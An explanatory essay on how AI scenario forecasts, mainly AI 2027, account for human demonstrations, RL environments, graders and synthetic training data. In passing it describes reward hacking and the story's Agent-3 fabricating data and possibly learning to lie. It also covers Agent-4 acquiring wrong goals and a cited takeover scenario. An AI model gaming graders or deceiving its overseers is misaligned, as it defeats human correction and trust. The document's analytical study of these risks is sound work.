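# How AI scenario forecasts portray human data work and simulated training environments

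## Scenario forecasts, and how models learn from recorded work and simulated tasks

A scenario forecast is a dated, detailed story of how artificial intelligence (AI) might develop, written so that readers can judge its plausibility. Several such stories follow an AI company through the late 2020s as it trains a system that takes over AI research. The most detailed is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which a small group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2025. In these stories, the company pays people to record their work, then its models start producing training tasks, and at some point human input stops mattering. Whether that order of events is believable depends on how models learn and on what each kind of training material costs to make.

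### From predicting text to imitating work

Developers begin training a neural network by showing it billions or trillions of examples of text and adjusting it, over weeks or months, until it is good at predicting what comes next. Given "Pleased to meet", for example, it should output "you". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, calls the result a base model, which has broad knowledge but needs further training to do a particular job well.

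A small software bug can show what the later stages add. Django, a free toolkit for building websites, once accepted usernames that ended in a line break, an invisible character that usernames shouldn't contain. The pattern for valid names ended in a dollar sign, which in the programming language Python matches at the end of the text but also just before a final line break. The fix replaces the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end, and makes the same change in a second pattern a few lines down.

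A base model has been trained on a great deal of code like this, possibly including this exact repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash little more than the bug's reference number, and the model reproduced the new pattern and the line numbers. Such recall doesn't help with a bug whose answer nobody has published.

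So developers next train the model to imitate demonstrations, which are step-by-step records of a person or model doing a task. The person is often a data contractor, someone paid, usually through an outside firm, to produce, record or grade work for training. For the username bug, a contractor might record themselves reading the complaint, typing in a name with a line break to see the fault, finding the right file, changing the first pattern, noticing that the second has the same flaw, and running the project's tests. Training then makes the model more likely to take each recorded step in the situation where the contractor took it.

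Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI. They found that developers favour this method when good recordings are easy to get but reliable scoring is not. One good recording of a task is enough to train on, but it shows only one way to do the task. It leaves out repairs that the contractor didn't try and how to recover from mistakes that the contractor never made.

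Models can also write demonstrations for other models. These are a form of synthetic data, which is training material that AI models produce and developers usually filter before use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have tuned a capable model on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. A company with the most capable model has no stronger one to copy, so it must let its model attempt tasks and have some way to tell which attempts worked.

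### Environments and graders

A reinforcement learning (RL) environment is a simulated workplace or problem in which a model acts and receives a score, so that training can strengthen the behavior that scored well. For the username bug, the environment is a copy of Django from just before the repair, with tools for reading and editing files and running programs. The model gets the complaint but no worked solution.

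The model can learn from this task because a grader scores each attempt. A grader can be a test, rubric, model or person. Here it is a set of automatic tests that the model can't see. One test submits a name with a trailing line break and checks that the code rejects it, so the test fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. Others check that the code still accepts ordinary names. If any test fails, the attempt fails. SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real bugs and other reported problems that developers long used to compare coding models, works this way.

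The model then attempts the same task many times, and common RL methods compare the attempts. If 2 of 64 succeed, the average score is about 0.03, and training makes the steps in the two successes more likely because they scored far above that average. If all 64 fail or all 64 succeed, no attempt stands out and the model learns nothing. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% chance per attempt, 64 independent attempts produce at least one success 73% of the time, but at 0.1%, even 128 attempts do so only 12% of the time.

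RL needs all this repetition because it has low sample efficiency, meaning that it takes a lot of data to learn a skill. A junior programmer, by contrast, may well watch for that dollar sign after seeing the username repair once. Barber and Denain report that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to make, and they cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that training uses about $2,400 of computing power on each one. In the scenarios, human data might become less important because models learn to make the data themselves, or because they become more sample-efficient and need much less of it.

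### A bug that a model makes

In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to make such tasks. They collected 13,407 real bug fixes from 688 code projects and reversed each one, so that the model was given the working file and learned to produce the broken one. This taught it to introduce bugs like those people write.

The model can then take any working file and propose a damaging edit. A program applies the edit, runs the project's own tests, and keeps the task only if a test that used to pass now fails. Another model writes the complaint a user might have sent. Given the repaired username check, the model might put the dollar sign back, or it might remove the hyphen from the permitted characters, so that the check would reject usernames like Anne-Marie.

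Another method, used in *BugPilot* (2025), has a coding agent try to add a feature to a program and turns whatever it accidentally breaks into a task. The instructions in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) tell a model to damage a program deliberately by deleting working code and then weakening the tests that would have caught the damage.

Artificial bugs are not obviously worse than real ones. Three experienced engineers compared bugs from the better version of Chen and colleagues' system with real bugs, and in 61.2% of cases the majority judged the artificial bug more likely to occur in ordinary development. The artificial bugs were also harder. Four coding models solved between 17% and 37% of them, compared with 70% to 97% of the real tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

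No contractor wrote these tasks, but they depend on a lot of human work. Programmers made the original repairs and wrote the tests used to determine whether a new bug counts. Such tests are freely available for software projects, but not for most other kinds of work.

### When the grader is wrong

Even on short tasks with ready-made tests, a code change can pass the tests without being a good repair. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human repairs that their projects had accepted. After adjusting for that strictness, METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of these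 changes were just untidy, while others broke something else or failed to fix the problem. The models had one try each and no feedback, and the newest dated from September 2025, so the result is better evidence about automated graders than about current models.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models did not reliably solve, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The tests for one task required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor but had to withdraw the recommendation because it estimated, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken.

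A loose grader does more harm in training than in a benchmark, because the model learns whatever the grader rewards. This can lead to reward hacking, where the model scores well without doing the task, for instance by looking up a later version of the project in which the bug is already fixed. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as a key mark of a good environment, and one founder said that achieving it takes "many many iterations".

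### Why long tasks are harder to supply

The username repair takes a few minutes, but the scenarios focus much more on long-horizon tasks, which take a skilled person many hours, days or longer and need planning and correction along the way. Eli Lifland, who worked full-time on *AI 2027*, described the skill these tasks require in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. He said it includes noticing and correcting one's mistakes, breaking a problem down, and telling whether an approach is working or it's time to switch.

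Recording such work means paying for every hour of it. At an illustrative wage of $100 an hour, an eight-hour demonstration costs $800 and a four-week one costs $16,000, before anyone checks its quality.

METR's experience gives some idea of the real difficulty, although its aim is to measure models, not train them. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers estimated the length of 170 tasks from how long skilled people took to do them. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a METR researcher, estimated that timing people on the main set cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Those tasks were short by the scenarios' standards. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less, and by February 2026 models were close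 to the limit of what even an expanded set could measure.

Rein told AXRP that creating the tasks was harder and more expensive than timing people on them. Replies to a forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, mention several researcher-years spent on human timings. They also point out that most tasks of 16 hours or more are not fully self-contained, so a simulation has to include whatever the worker would normally ask about or look up. One set of long tasks that METR built with Epoch AI seems to have become partly too easy during development.

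Grading also gets worse as tasks get longer. A test at the end produces one result for thousands of steps, with little indication of which steps mattered. For a month of research, there may be no test. A model also has more chances to go wrong on a long task, so its success rate can fall to the level where it usually learns nothing from 128 attempts. This is a good reason for a company to buy demonstrations of long tasks first, because imitation can raise the success rate enough for RL to have successful attempts to reinforce.

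### What the authors claim for their stories

The AI Futures Project says *AI 2027* aims for "predictive accuracy" and is not a recommendation. The team wrote it period by period, drawing on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The title uses the year the team thought most likely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, though its median estimate was somewhat later. The team considers the forecast much better grounded through the end of 2026 than afterwards, when AI starts to speed up AI research substantially. The passage on paid recordings is set in January 2027, just after the better-grounded period.

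A detailed forecast is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Lifland acknowledged this to AXRP, saying that vague statements are more likely to be true but that he thinks it valuable to work through specific hypotheses even when each is improbable. Choosing the most likely outcome at every step doesn't solve the problem. If each month has a 3% chance of a startling event, a forecast built this way will never include one, though the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%.

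The team aimed for the most likely outcome on the large points, such as timing and government involvement, and filled in the rest with specific details. Lifland recalled giving the specific goals of the story's AI systems perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. He also said that the published forecasts of timelines and takeoff speed mainly explain the team's reasoning, and that the team did not simply compute the story from them, partly because changing its dates would have required a lot of rewriting.

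It would therefore be unfair to mark *AI 2027* down over one figure, such as the billions of dollars its fictional company spends on recordings, but readers can reasonably ask whether a major claim depends on a detail that nobody has defended.

Other scenarios need a different standard. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) describes a bad case in which a misaligned system gains control of the world, and it should be read as something that might happen, as its title says. AI Futures Project describes its *AI 2040* as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence by ten years, which the group thinks is plausible enough to aim for. Governments tend to use scenarios in sets to test whether a policy would hold up in several different futures, and a set can serve this purpose even if all but one of its scenarios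 never happen. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes four scenarios from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, which range from stagnation to accelerating progress.

A scenario in which AI takes over AI research has to explain where the training material comes from. Readers can judge that explanation by asking who supplies the material, when models take over supplying it, and what is supposed to make human input unnecessary. The second question is easy to answer too quickly, because models may take over only part of the supply. For example, a model may break the username check and write the complaint, but people still wrote the tests that tell a good repair from a bad one.

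## AI 2027: from paid recordings to environments built by models

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its competitors. The AI Futures Project invented it to avoid singling out a real company. OpenBrain's best public model in late 2025 is Agent-0, and Agent-1 helps with the company's research through 2026. Agents 2, 3 and 4 arrive between January and September 2027. OpenBrain pays people to record their work as training data for Agent-2. By the time of Agent-4, AI systems write the code for the training tasks, attempt the tasks and score the attempts.

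### What Agent-1 is missing

In AI 2027, models already produce training data in 2025. If a model is much better at Python than at an obscure programming language, OpenBrain generates synthetic examples in that language if it thinks the skill is worth having. OpenBrain also builds a curriculum to teach Agent-1 to use Slack, the workplace chat program. Agent-1 is especially good at AI research because OpenBrain focuses on that area, has a lot of its own code to train on, and can check code automatically.

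But Agent-1 is bad at long-horizon tasks, even simple ones like winning a video game it hasn't played before. AI 2027 compares it to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". This weakness is acceptable in an assistant, since people can usually split a day's work into smaller pieces for it, but it is serious in a system that is supposed to take over the research.

AI 2027 uses an "AI R&D progress multiplier" (R&D is research and development) to track how much the models speed up research. Agent-1's multiplier in early 2026 is 1.5, which means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for all the work, including the wait for experiments to finish, so a model that writes code 30 times faster than a person has a multiplier far below 30. It covers only better algorithms, which AI 2027 credits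 with about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore speeds up overall progress by about (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5 times, which AI 2027 rounds to 5.

The multiplier measures the speed of progress, and a high speed may not last. In the team's example, the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every year, and a multiplier of 100 makes it halve every 3.65 days. The cost might stop falling after 5 to 10 halvings, because the AI would soon run into the diminishing returns that human researchers would have met years later.

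| Time in the story | Model doing the research | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

If each multiplier holds until the next one, OpenBrain makes about 63 months of ordinary algorithmic progress between the start of January and the end of August 2027, including 25 months' worth in August alone. This matters for judging the later claims about data, because the models in the story become much better learners by September after more than five years' worth of research at the old pace. However, the multipliers depend on the training in January and March having worked.

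### January 2027: what Agent-2 learns from

OpenBrain trains Agent-2 on "copious amounts" of filtered synthetic data. AI 2027 gives rejection sampling as an example of a filter: a model answers the same question many times, and training uses only the answers that pass a check. This part of the scenario is not speculative, because DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had already used the method for its R1 model and Meta had used it for Llama 3.1.

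OpenBrain also pays "billions of dollars for human laborers to record themselves solving long-horizon tasks". These recordings are demonstrations, like the one of the username repair but much longer. The company trains Agent-2 with RL almost continuously on a growing collection of video games, coding challenges and research tasks. It updates the model every day on data that the previous day's version generated, so the model never really finishes training. The model therefore generates much of its daily training data even in the one month when the story has people recording their work.

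A footnote explains the billions. Roughly 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour, for 2,000 hours a year, cost $4 billion a year.

That buys 40 million hours of work. If every paid hour ended up in a usable recording, OpenBrain would get 5 million recordings of an eight-hour day, 1 million of a 40-hour week, or about 235,000 of a 170-hour month. The real numbers would be lower, since somebody has to write the tasks, check the recordings and throw out the bad ones. If this took half the hours, there would be fewer than 120,000 month-long recordings. The same money would buy 2 million to 20 million RL tasks at the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain reported.

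OpenBrain could afford it. In the story's figures for 2026, the AI Futures Project gives the company $35 billion in revenue and $40 billion in computing costs. A year of recordings would equal about 11% of the revenue and a tenth of the computing bill. (Computing alone already costs more than the company earns, so the money would presumably come from investors.)

AI 2027 compares OpenBrain's security in early 2026 to that of a tech company with about 3,000 employees. If OpenBrain is about that size, it has between six and seven contractors for every employee, though none of the contractors appears as a character.

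The team doesn't explain why it chose 20,000. The footnote calculates the cost of a workforce but doesn't estimate how many recordings Agent-2 needs, how long they should be or what they should show. Doubling or halving the figure would change nothing else in the story. The calculation is a reasonable way to make "billions" concrete, but it doesn't show whether billions would be enough.

Money also can't speed up the recording of long tasks, because a year of work takes a year to record. According to *Long form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years*, a reply to the scenario, the AI 2027 team expects an AI that outdoes the best human programmers to need a time horizon of about ten years on METR's tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can reliably do. Because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, the ten years correspond to about six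 months on real jobs.

A six-month recording takes about 1,000 hours and costs $100,000, so $4 billion would pay for 40,000 of them. But contractors who start in January would finish in July, and the superhuman programmer arrives in March in the scenario. Unless OpenBrain started buying well before January, the recordings available by then could only cover tasks lasting a few weeks or months. The models would have to learn to handle longer tasks by generalising or through RL.

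### Why the team thought more training might be enough

Lifland told AXRP that when he and Kokotajlo began writing in 2024, Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things other than long-horizon work. Developers hadn't yet scaled up training on long tasks very much, so perhaps a few more orders of magnitude of that training would be enough.

Kokotajlo also couldn't find a benchmark that, on current trends, would still be unsolved after 2027. METR's time-horizon measurements later became the team's most useful evidence. Lifland's dates were later than Kokotajlo's. Around the time of publication, Lifland's median for AI that is broadly better than people was about 2031.

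This was an intuition about the amount of training, and it didn't specify what the training would consist of. The use of paid recordings can't grow by many orders of magnitude. If a company was spending $4 million a year on recordings of long tasks, a thousandfold increase would cost $4 billion a year, and a second would cost $4 trillion. RL can grow further because the model does the tasks itself, as long as there are enough good tasks and graders. One early reader of *AI 2027* said their own view depended on this. Nobody had yet published how this kind of RL behaved at a much larger scale, or which inputs would run short.

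Lifland made another argument on AXRP that bears on the recordings, though he offered it to explain why time horizons might grow faster and faster. He said that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks takes quite a few new skills, but a model that can do a 100-year task already has nearly everything it needs for a 500-year one, because both depend on the same long-horizon skills. He admitted that he had trouble stating this in a formally sound way.

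If he is right, OpenBrain doesn't need recordings of six-month projects, because one-month projects would teach most of the same skills. That seems quite plausible for habits like checking intermediate results. It's less plausible for research taste, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was good, and a shorter recording would end before then. The team seems to agree that taste is harder. Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human experts at designing and carrying out experiments, but its research taste only matches the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists.

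### March 2027: environments for research taste

By March, three huge datacenters full of Agent-2 copies produce synthetic data day and night, and another two update the model. Thousands more copies work as researchers and make two major advances. One lets a model reason and remember in long lists of numbers, which hold far more information than words. The other is a training method called iterated distillation and amplification. OpenBrain uses both advances in Agent-3.

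Agent-3 is better and faster at coding than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which the AI Futures Project considers equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. This workforce raises the progress multiplier only from 3 to 4, because coding was just one of the things holding research back and Agent-3 is still weak at other research skills. Research taste has been especially hard to train because of "longer feedback loops and less data availability".

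This is the story's clearest case of a data shortage holding a model back, and OpenBrain solves it almost at once. In AI 2027, automated coding lets OpenBrain "quickly churn out high-quality training environments" for research taste and for coordination among many copies. In earlier environments, a model received some chips and instructions for an experiment and was scored as if it were an engineer. In the new ones, a thousand copies get a few hundred chips, an internet connection and some research challenges, and must make progress together, with higher scores for more impressive results.

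Automated coding would help build environments, which are largely software. A company that can write unlimited software can build simulated offices, tools and experiments very cheaply. But an environment also needs a grader, in this case one that can tell whether research is impressive, and faster coding doesn't provide one.

It also doesn't make the feedback loops much shorter. Suppose training compares 64 attempts at each challenge, and each attempt occupies 1,000 copies for a week. One challenge then needs 64,000 copies, so all 200,000 could work on only three challenges at a time. They use 6% of OpenBrain's computing power. If the company gave this training half instead, it could run about 26 challenges at a time and finish roughly 300 by June. By comparison, Chen and colleagues used 13,407 bug fixes just to teach a small model to break code.

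OpenBrain could use shorter challenges, compare fewer attempts, or score parts of an attempt separately. Still, the calculation shows why it would need to learn a lot from each expensive attempt. In the story, it does this through iterated distillation and amplification.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

The method starts with a model, M0. Amplification means using far more computing power than usual on each answer to get better answers, for example by letting M0 think for longer, running many copies in parallel, and checking the results carefully to keep only the best. Distillation means training a new model, M1, to reach the same answers quickly and with much less computing power. M1 should then be better than M0 without amplification, so the company can amplify M1, distil the result into M2 and repeat the process.

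AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, worked in a similar way. Its neural network could suggest a move quickly. A search through many possible continuations found a better move but took much more computation. Training then taught the network to suggest such moves immediately, so the next search started from a stronger network. This worked because the rules of Go determine who has won.

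In the story, Agent-3 amplifies itself by thinking for longer, using tools or consulting other copies, and it often discovers a mistake or has a new idea as it does so. This produces many records of research attempts, each labeled as a success or failure. OpenBrain then uses RL to train Agent-3 to reach in one step the results that had taken it a long chain of thought.

The AI Futures Project notes that early versions of this method have worked for years on tasks with a clear answer, such as math and coding problems, because amplification often needs a reliable signal of what is correct. Research usually has no such signal. The team addresses this in one sentence, saying that by this point in the scenario models have become "sufficiently good at verifying more subjective things", such as the quality of a piece of work. Nearly everything OpenBrain's models later learn about research depends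 on this being true, but the team gives no experiment or trend to support it.

Even a mediocre judge of this kind could improve a model a great deal over several rounds of training. Suppose a model writes a good research plan one time in ten, and a judge accepts 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones. Out of 100 plans, the judge accepts 9 good ones and 27 bad ones. If training makes the model write plans like the accepted ones, 25% of its next plans will be good. Three more rounds with the same judge raise that share to 50%, then 75%, then 90%, because the judge accepts good plans at three times the rate of bad ones, which triples the ratio of good plans to bad in each round.

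The team's claim is more plausible than it looks because the judge doesn't need to be nearly perfect. But the calculation assumes that the judge keeps rejecting 70% of bad plans, and reward hacking could lower that rate. If the judge eventually accepts 90% of both good and bad plans, the model stops improving while its scores remain high.

In April 2027, the scenario's Agent-3 model uses statistical tricks to make dull experimental results look exciting, and before its honesty training it sometimes makes up data. The rate of these incidents falls as training goes on, but OpenBrain can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying. People need several days to check what it does in one. Its successor, Agent-4, has the wrong goals, partly because the training process can't distinguish honest claims from claims that only look honest "outside a fairly narrow, checkable domain".

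The team rightly treats all of this as a danger to human control, but it should also hurt the models' research ability. A training process that can't tell honest claims from honest-looking ones may also struggle to tell good research from good-looking research. In the story, however, bad grading damages the models' honesty and leaves their research skill more or less intact.

This is partly defensible, because OpenBrain mostly wants its models to be good at AI research, and much of that research can eventually be checked by training a model with the new method and measuring whether it improved. A grader could even score research taste by running the experiments a model chose and seeing which were useful. The team says that researchers can easily catch dishonest answers on well-defined machine learning tasks, and that research on keeping AI under control is inherently harder to train for.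 But checking research by running experiments uses a lot of computing power, which is OpenBrain's scarcest resource. This defence also wouldn't justify the broader claim that the method now works on "many tasks", including those where there is nothing to measure.

### June to September 2027: from useful researchers to spectators

In May, the US government requires security clearances for anyone working on OpenBrain's models, and the company loses some staff. Their departure hurts OpenBrain only somewhat because AI already does so much of the work.

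By June, most of OpenBrain's human employees can't usefully contribute. Some slow their AI teams down by micromanaging them. The best researchers still help, because their taste and planning have been hard for the models to copy. But when they propose an idea, they are often told immediately that the AI tested it three weeks ago and found it unpromising.

The AI Futures Project estimates that research would slow by 50% without the human researchers, which would cut a multiplier of 10 to 5. By this measure, the remaining human contribution is worth five times the entire pre-AI research effort, because each good decision now directs a huge workforce. The scenario also states that most of the staff are useless, which is consistent with the estimate if a few people with good taste account for nearly all of the 50%. The estimate also implies that the March environments still haven't solved the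 problem of research taste three months later.

AI 2027 dates the superhuman AI researcher, a system that beats the best people at every mental task in AI research, to August. In September, each copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human speed. The scenario describes no new source of data about taste between June, when the models still need human taste, and August, when they surpass it. Presumably the environments and training method from March have had time to work.

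Agent-4 is also a much better learner, though still around 4,000 times less efficient than the human brain. The AI Futures Project estimates that a brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, or 10^24 over the roughly 10^9 seconds a 30-year-old has lived. Agent-4's design would need 4,000 times as many, or 4 × 10^27, to match a particular person's skills. In the scenario, OpenBrain used the same amount of computing to train Agent-1, which couldn't win an unfamiliar video game.

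This measures computing power, not data. A learner might use less computing power and still need as many examples, or it might learn from very few examples by spending far more computing power on each one. Elsewhere the team says that Agent-4's new learning algorithms make it more data-efficient, but doesn't say by how much.

Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3, and OpenBrain then trains huge groups of copies to work together on long tasks. Most of the tasks take place in simulations, but some are real AI research. Copies of Agent-3 and Agent-4 grade both how well Agent-4 did and whether it behaved acceptably, and OpenBrain uses the grades in training. AI 2027 no longer describes any role for people in producing or grading the material. The real research tasks matter because their experiments can show that an idea is wrong even when every copy of Agent-4 rates it highly.

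### When contractors, engineers and researchers stop mattering

OpenBrain stops needing its engineers for coding in March, when Agent-3 outperforms the best of them, but it keeps them on to manage the AI teams. Most of the staff are no longer useful by June. The best researchers still are, but they know this will last only a few more months. By September, OpenBrain's people can barely follow what Agent-4 is doing.

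*AI 2027* gives no date by which OpenBrain stops paying contractors. They appear in January 2027 and are not mentioned again, which could mean that the payments end or only that the story moves on to other things. The 50% estimate in June doesn't settle the question, because it covers the company's own researchers. OpenBrain could still be spending $4 billion a year on recordings in September without contradicting anything in the scenario, so *AI 2027* doesn't predict the end of paid human data in early 2027.

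The story splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. Contractors don't return in either ending.

If the committee votes to continue, Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which arrives in November. Agent-5 can use "easily available materials" to teach itself to outperform top human experts in fields where it has had no specific training. The AI Futures Project allows for a short period in 2028 when some people are still better at niche skills, since Agent-5 has only a few months of experience in most professions. It compensates by having read everything, thinking very hard and learning faster than any human. The company no longer has an obvious reason to buy recordings, because its model can learn from existing material. Many people still work for the AI, but they build factories, and Agent-5 directs them through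 their phones and augmented-reality glasses.

If the committee votes to slow down, people become important again, this time as a kind of grader for the model's goals. OpenBrain brings in outside experts on controlling AI, shuts Agent-4 down, and trains a model called Safer-1, which reasons in English so that people can read its thoughts. They try out different training environments and read its reasoning to see which goals it picked up. AI systems still do all the coding and most of the thinking, and they assess the model's research skills, but people check its goals because the company doesn't trust the AI to judge itself.

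The same ending also briefly suggests that data can be scarce. In early 2028, AI systems that design robots still need experience of the physical world, though less than human experts would. They have excellent simulations, and companies have already built large fleets of robots that supply data. AI 2027 doesn't mention paying anyone to demonstrate physical tasks.

### What readers objected to, and what the team replied

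One reader found most of the 2026 part plausible and didn't rule out that AI companies would be close to automating their research by early 2027. But they predicted that a system trained the way the story describes wouldn't have Agent-2's abilities, and they felt the story glossed over how agents go from unreliable to reliable sometime between 2025 and 2026.

Another commenter answered that by spring 2026 models might handle well-defined tasks of 8 to 16 hours, enough to automate much of the coding and routine experiments, though this commenter thought a 25% speed-up was likelier than the story's 50%. That's a reasonable defence of Agent-1, but it doesn't explain how Agent-2 gets better research taste than a quarter of OpenBrain's scientists. The recordings and research tasks would have to work very well to achieve that.

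A pseudonymous critic thought that data mattered more than *AI 2027* suggested. The critic said companies might be limited by how fast they could set up RL environments, and doubted that data could be treated as just another part of algorithmic progress. Romeo Dean, who worked on the scenario's forecasts of computing power, replied that the data in the scenario is nearly all synthetic. He added that where companies pay people with PhD-level expertise to label data, the company with the most money wins.

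Dean was discussing why America stays ahead of China in the story, and his reply adequately answers that question, but it doesn't show that data won't slow both countries down. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* lists *AI 2027* among the accounts in which an intelligence explosion requires only a fully automated research pipeline. That is a fair description of the story from March 2027 onwards, and Dean's reply suggests that he saw even January's recordings as a minor supplement.

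In an exchange about data efficiency, a reader asked whether the team expected AI to start improving itself rapidly before it could learn from as few examples as people do. If so, the reader thought, human workers might become more valuable, because only they could handle a new kind of problem after seeing one or two examples. Repair technicians and people who debug complicated systems would then be in great demand.

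Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the team's drafts, had already answered elsewhere that the changes in the story came partly from greater intelligence, partly from better planning and longer time horizons, and partly from speed. "Data efficiency comes later, downstream of the intelligence explosion," he wrote.

Another member of the team added that the models begin 2027 about as data-efficient as those of early 2025 and surpass humans by the end of the year, which leaves too little time for a boom in repair work. The team had wanted to write about data efficiency in the footnote on the human brain but couldn't settle on a good definition, so it used computing power instead.

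According to Alexander's reply, more efficient learning doesn't arrive until the explosion is well under way, so it can't help in March. Because OpenBrain's models learn inefficiently before then, they need a huge amount of training material, and for most of 2027 they have to produce it themselves. If the environments for research taste turn out badly, or the judges are too easy to fool, OpenBrain may never get the five years' worth of research that is supposed to produce Agent-4.

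The reader then identified the main disagreement as whether AI agents that still need a lot of data can design successors that don't. They could do so without contradiction, since human researchers improve learning algorithms without knowing how their own brains learn. But the agents would have to be good at the kind of research for which training data is hardest to get. The reader said they would probably bet against the agents succeeding and planned to look for a way to test the question before 2027.

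## How the AI 2027 authors' models and AI 2040 count data

The AI Futures Project published its calculations alongside *AI 2027*, and in December 2025 it replaced the ones for timelines and takeoff speed. The calculations include data as computing power OpenBrain spends generating it, and as part of a general factor for better software. They have no separate variable for work the company buys from people, so they can't show what would happen if it ran short of that work.

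### Computing power for synthetic data

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated how a leading AI company would divide its computing power, starting from what he thought OpenAI had done in 2024. For the last column, he assumed that the company would keep racing.

| Use of computing power | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
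| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Dean called this part of his forecast a best guess. (His text puts data generation at about 30% in 2027, though his table never goes above 27%.)

The share of computing power used to generate data hardly changes, but the company has 60 times as much in total by late 2027. Data generation therefore grows from the equivalent of 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024 to 3.3 million at the end of 2027. At Dean's prices, generating data costs about $28 billion over all of 2027, seven times the $4 billion a year that *AI 2027* allows for human recordings.

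Dean also guessed what the 2024 computing power had produced. OpenAI could have generated 500 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with its GPT-4o model and kept one in 16, or about 30 trillion. Another 5 trillion unfiltered tokens could have come from a larger model. More chips produce more text to choose from, but the company still needs a grader to select what to keep.

The largest change in the table is in research experiments. Dean expected experiments to become the main bottleneck once AI systems supplied plenty of research labor. A company mainly short of good training material would presumably put more of its chips into data, so the forecast assumes that experiments will limit progress more than data will.

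### Effective compute

The timelines forecast uses a single measure, effective compute, for everything that goes into a model. Lifland told AXRP that this is the computing power used to train the leading model, multiplied by a factor for more efficient algorithms and data. If a company trains a model with 10^26 operations and its methods are three times as efficient as those of a base year, the model has 3 × 10^26 operations of effective compute. The forecast then estimates how a model's time horizon grows as effective compute grows.

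Counting data as part of software progress is standard. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* does so too, and measures software progress by how much less training compute a company needs to reach the same capability. Its best estimate is that the compute needed falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

A company can raise the software factor by inventing a better training method or by paying experts to write better examples. The measure doesn't distinguish between the two, which is fine for describing past progress but makes it risky to extrapolate from that progress.

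Suppose a company's software factor triples every year, with better algorithms contributing a factor of 1.5 and newly bought human data a factor of 2. After three years, the software factor has grown 27-fold. If the company keeps its existing data but buys no more from the start, better algorithms alone raise the software factor only about 3.4-fold (1.5³), which gives an eighth of the effective compute the trend predicts. Extrapolating the tripling therefore assumes that the company keeps buying equally useful data or finds a replacement.

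The assumption becomes more demanding once AI speeds up research. In the story, OpenBrain has a progress multiplier of 10 in June 2027. If contractors still work at their usual pace, only the algorithmic part goes ten times faster. That part's factor of 1.5 is 37% of a tripling on a logarithmic scale, so software progress would run at 10 × 0.37 + 0.63 = 4.3 times its old speed. To get the full 10, OpenBrain would need ten months' worth of new human data every month, or models that could produce equally good data. The pseudonymous critic who objected to treating data as part of algorithmic progress was right that the distinction matters.

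### How much of the gain comes from data

The 1.5 and 2 are invented, but the AI researcher Beren (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data does account for most algorithmic progress. He wrote that Qwen3, a Chinese model, has almost the same design and training method as Meta's older Llama 2. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure material such as forum posts from 2008, but Qwen3 is far better overall, in his account mainly because its developers trained it on more data and chose data much closer to the skills people test.

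Beren admitted that he had no detailed evidence. He also pointed to the billions of dollars that AI companies pay experts to write questions, answers and reasoning, and thought it plausible that this spending was growing three- or fourfold a year. If sustaining the gains takes that much growth, the company in the example has to spend three or four times as much each year. Even at threefold growth, annual spending of $1 billion would reach $27 billion after three years.

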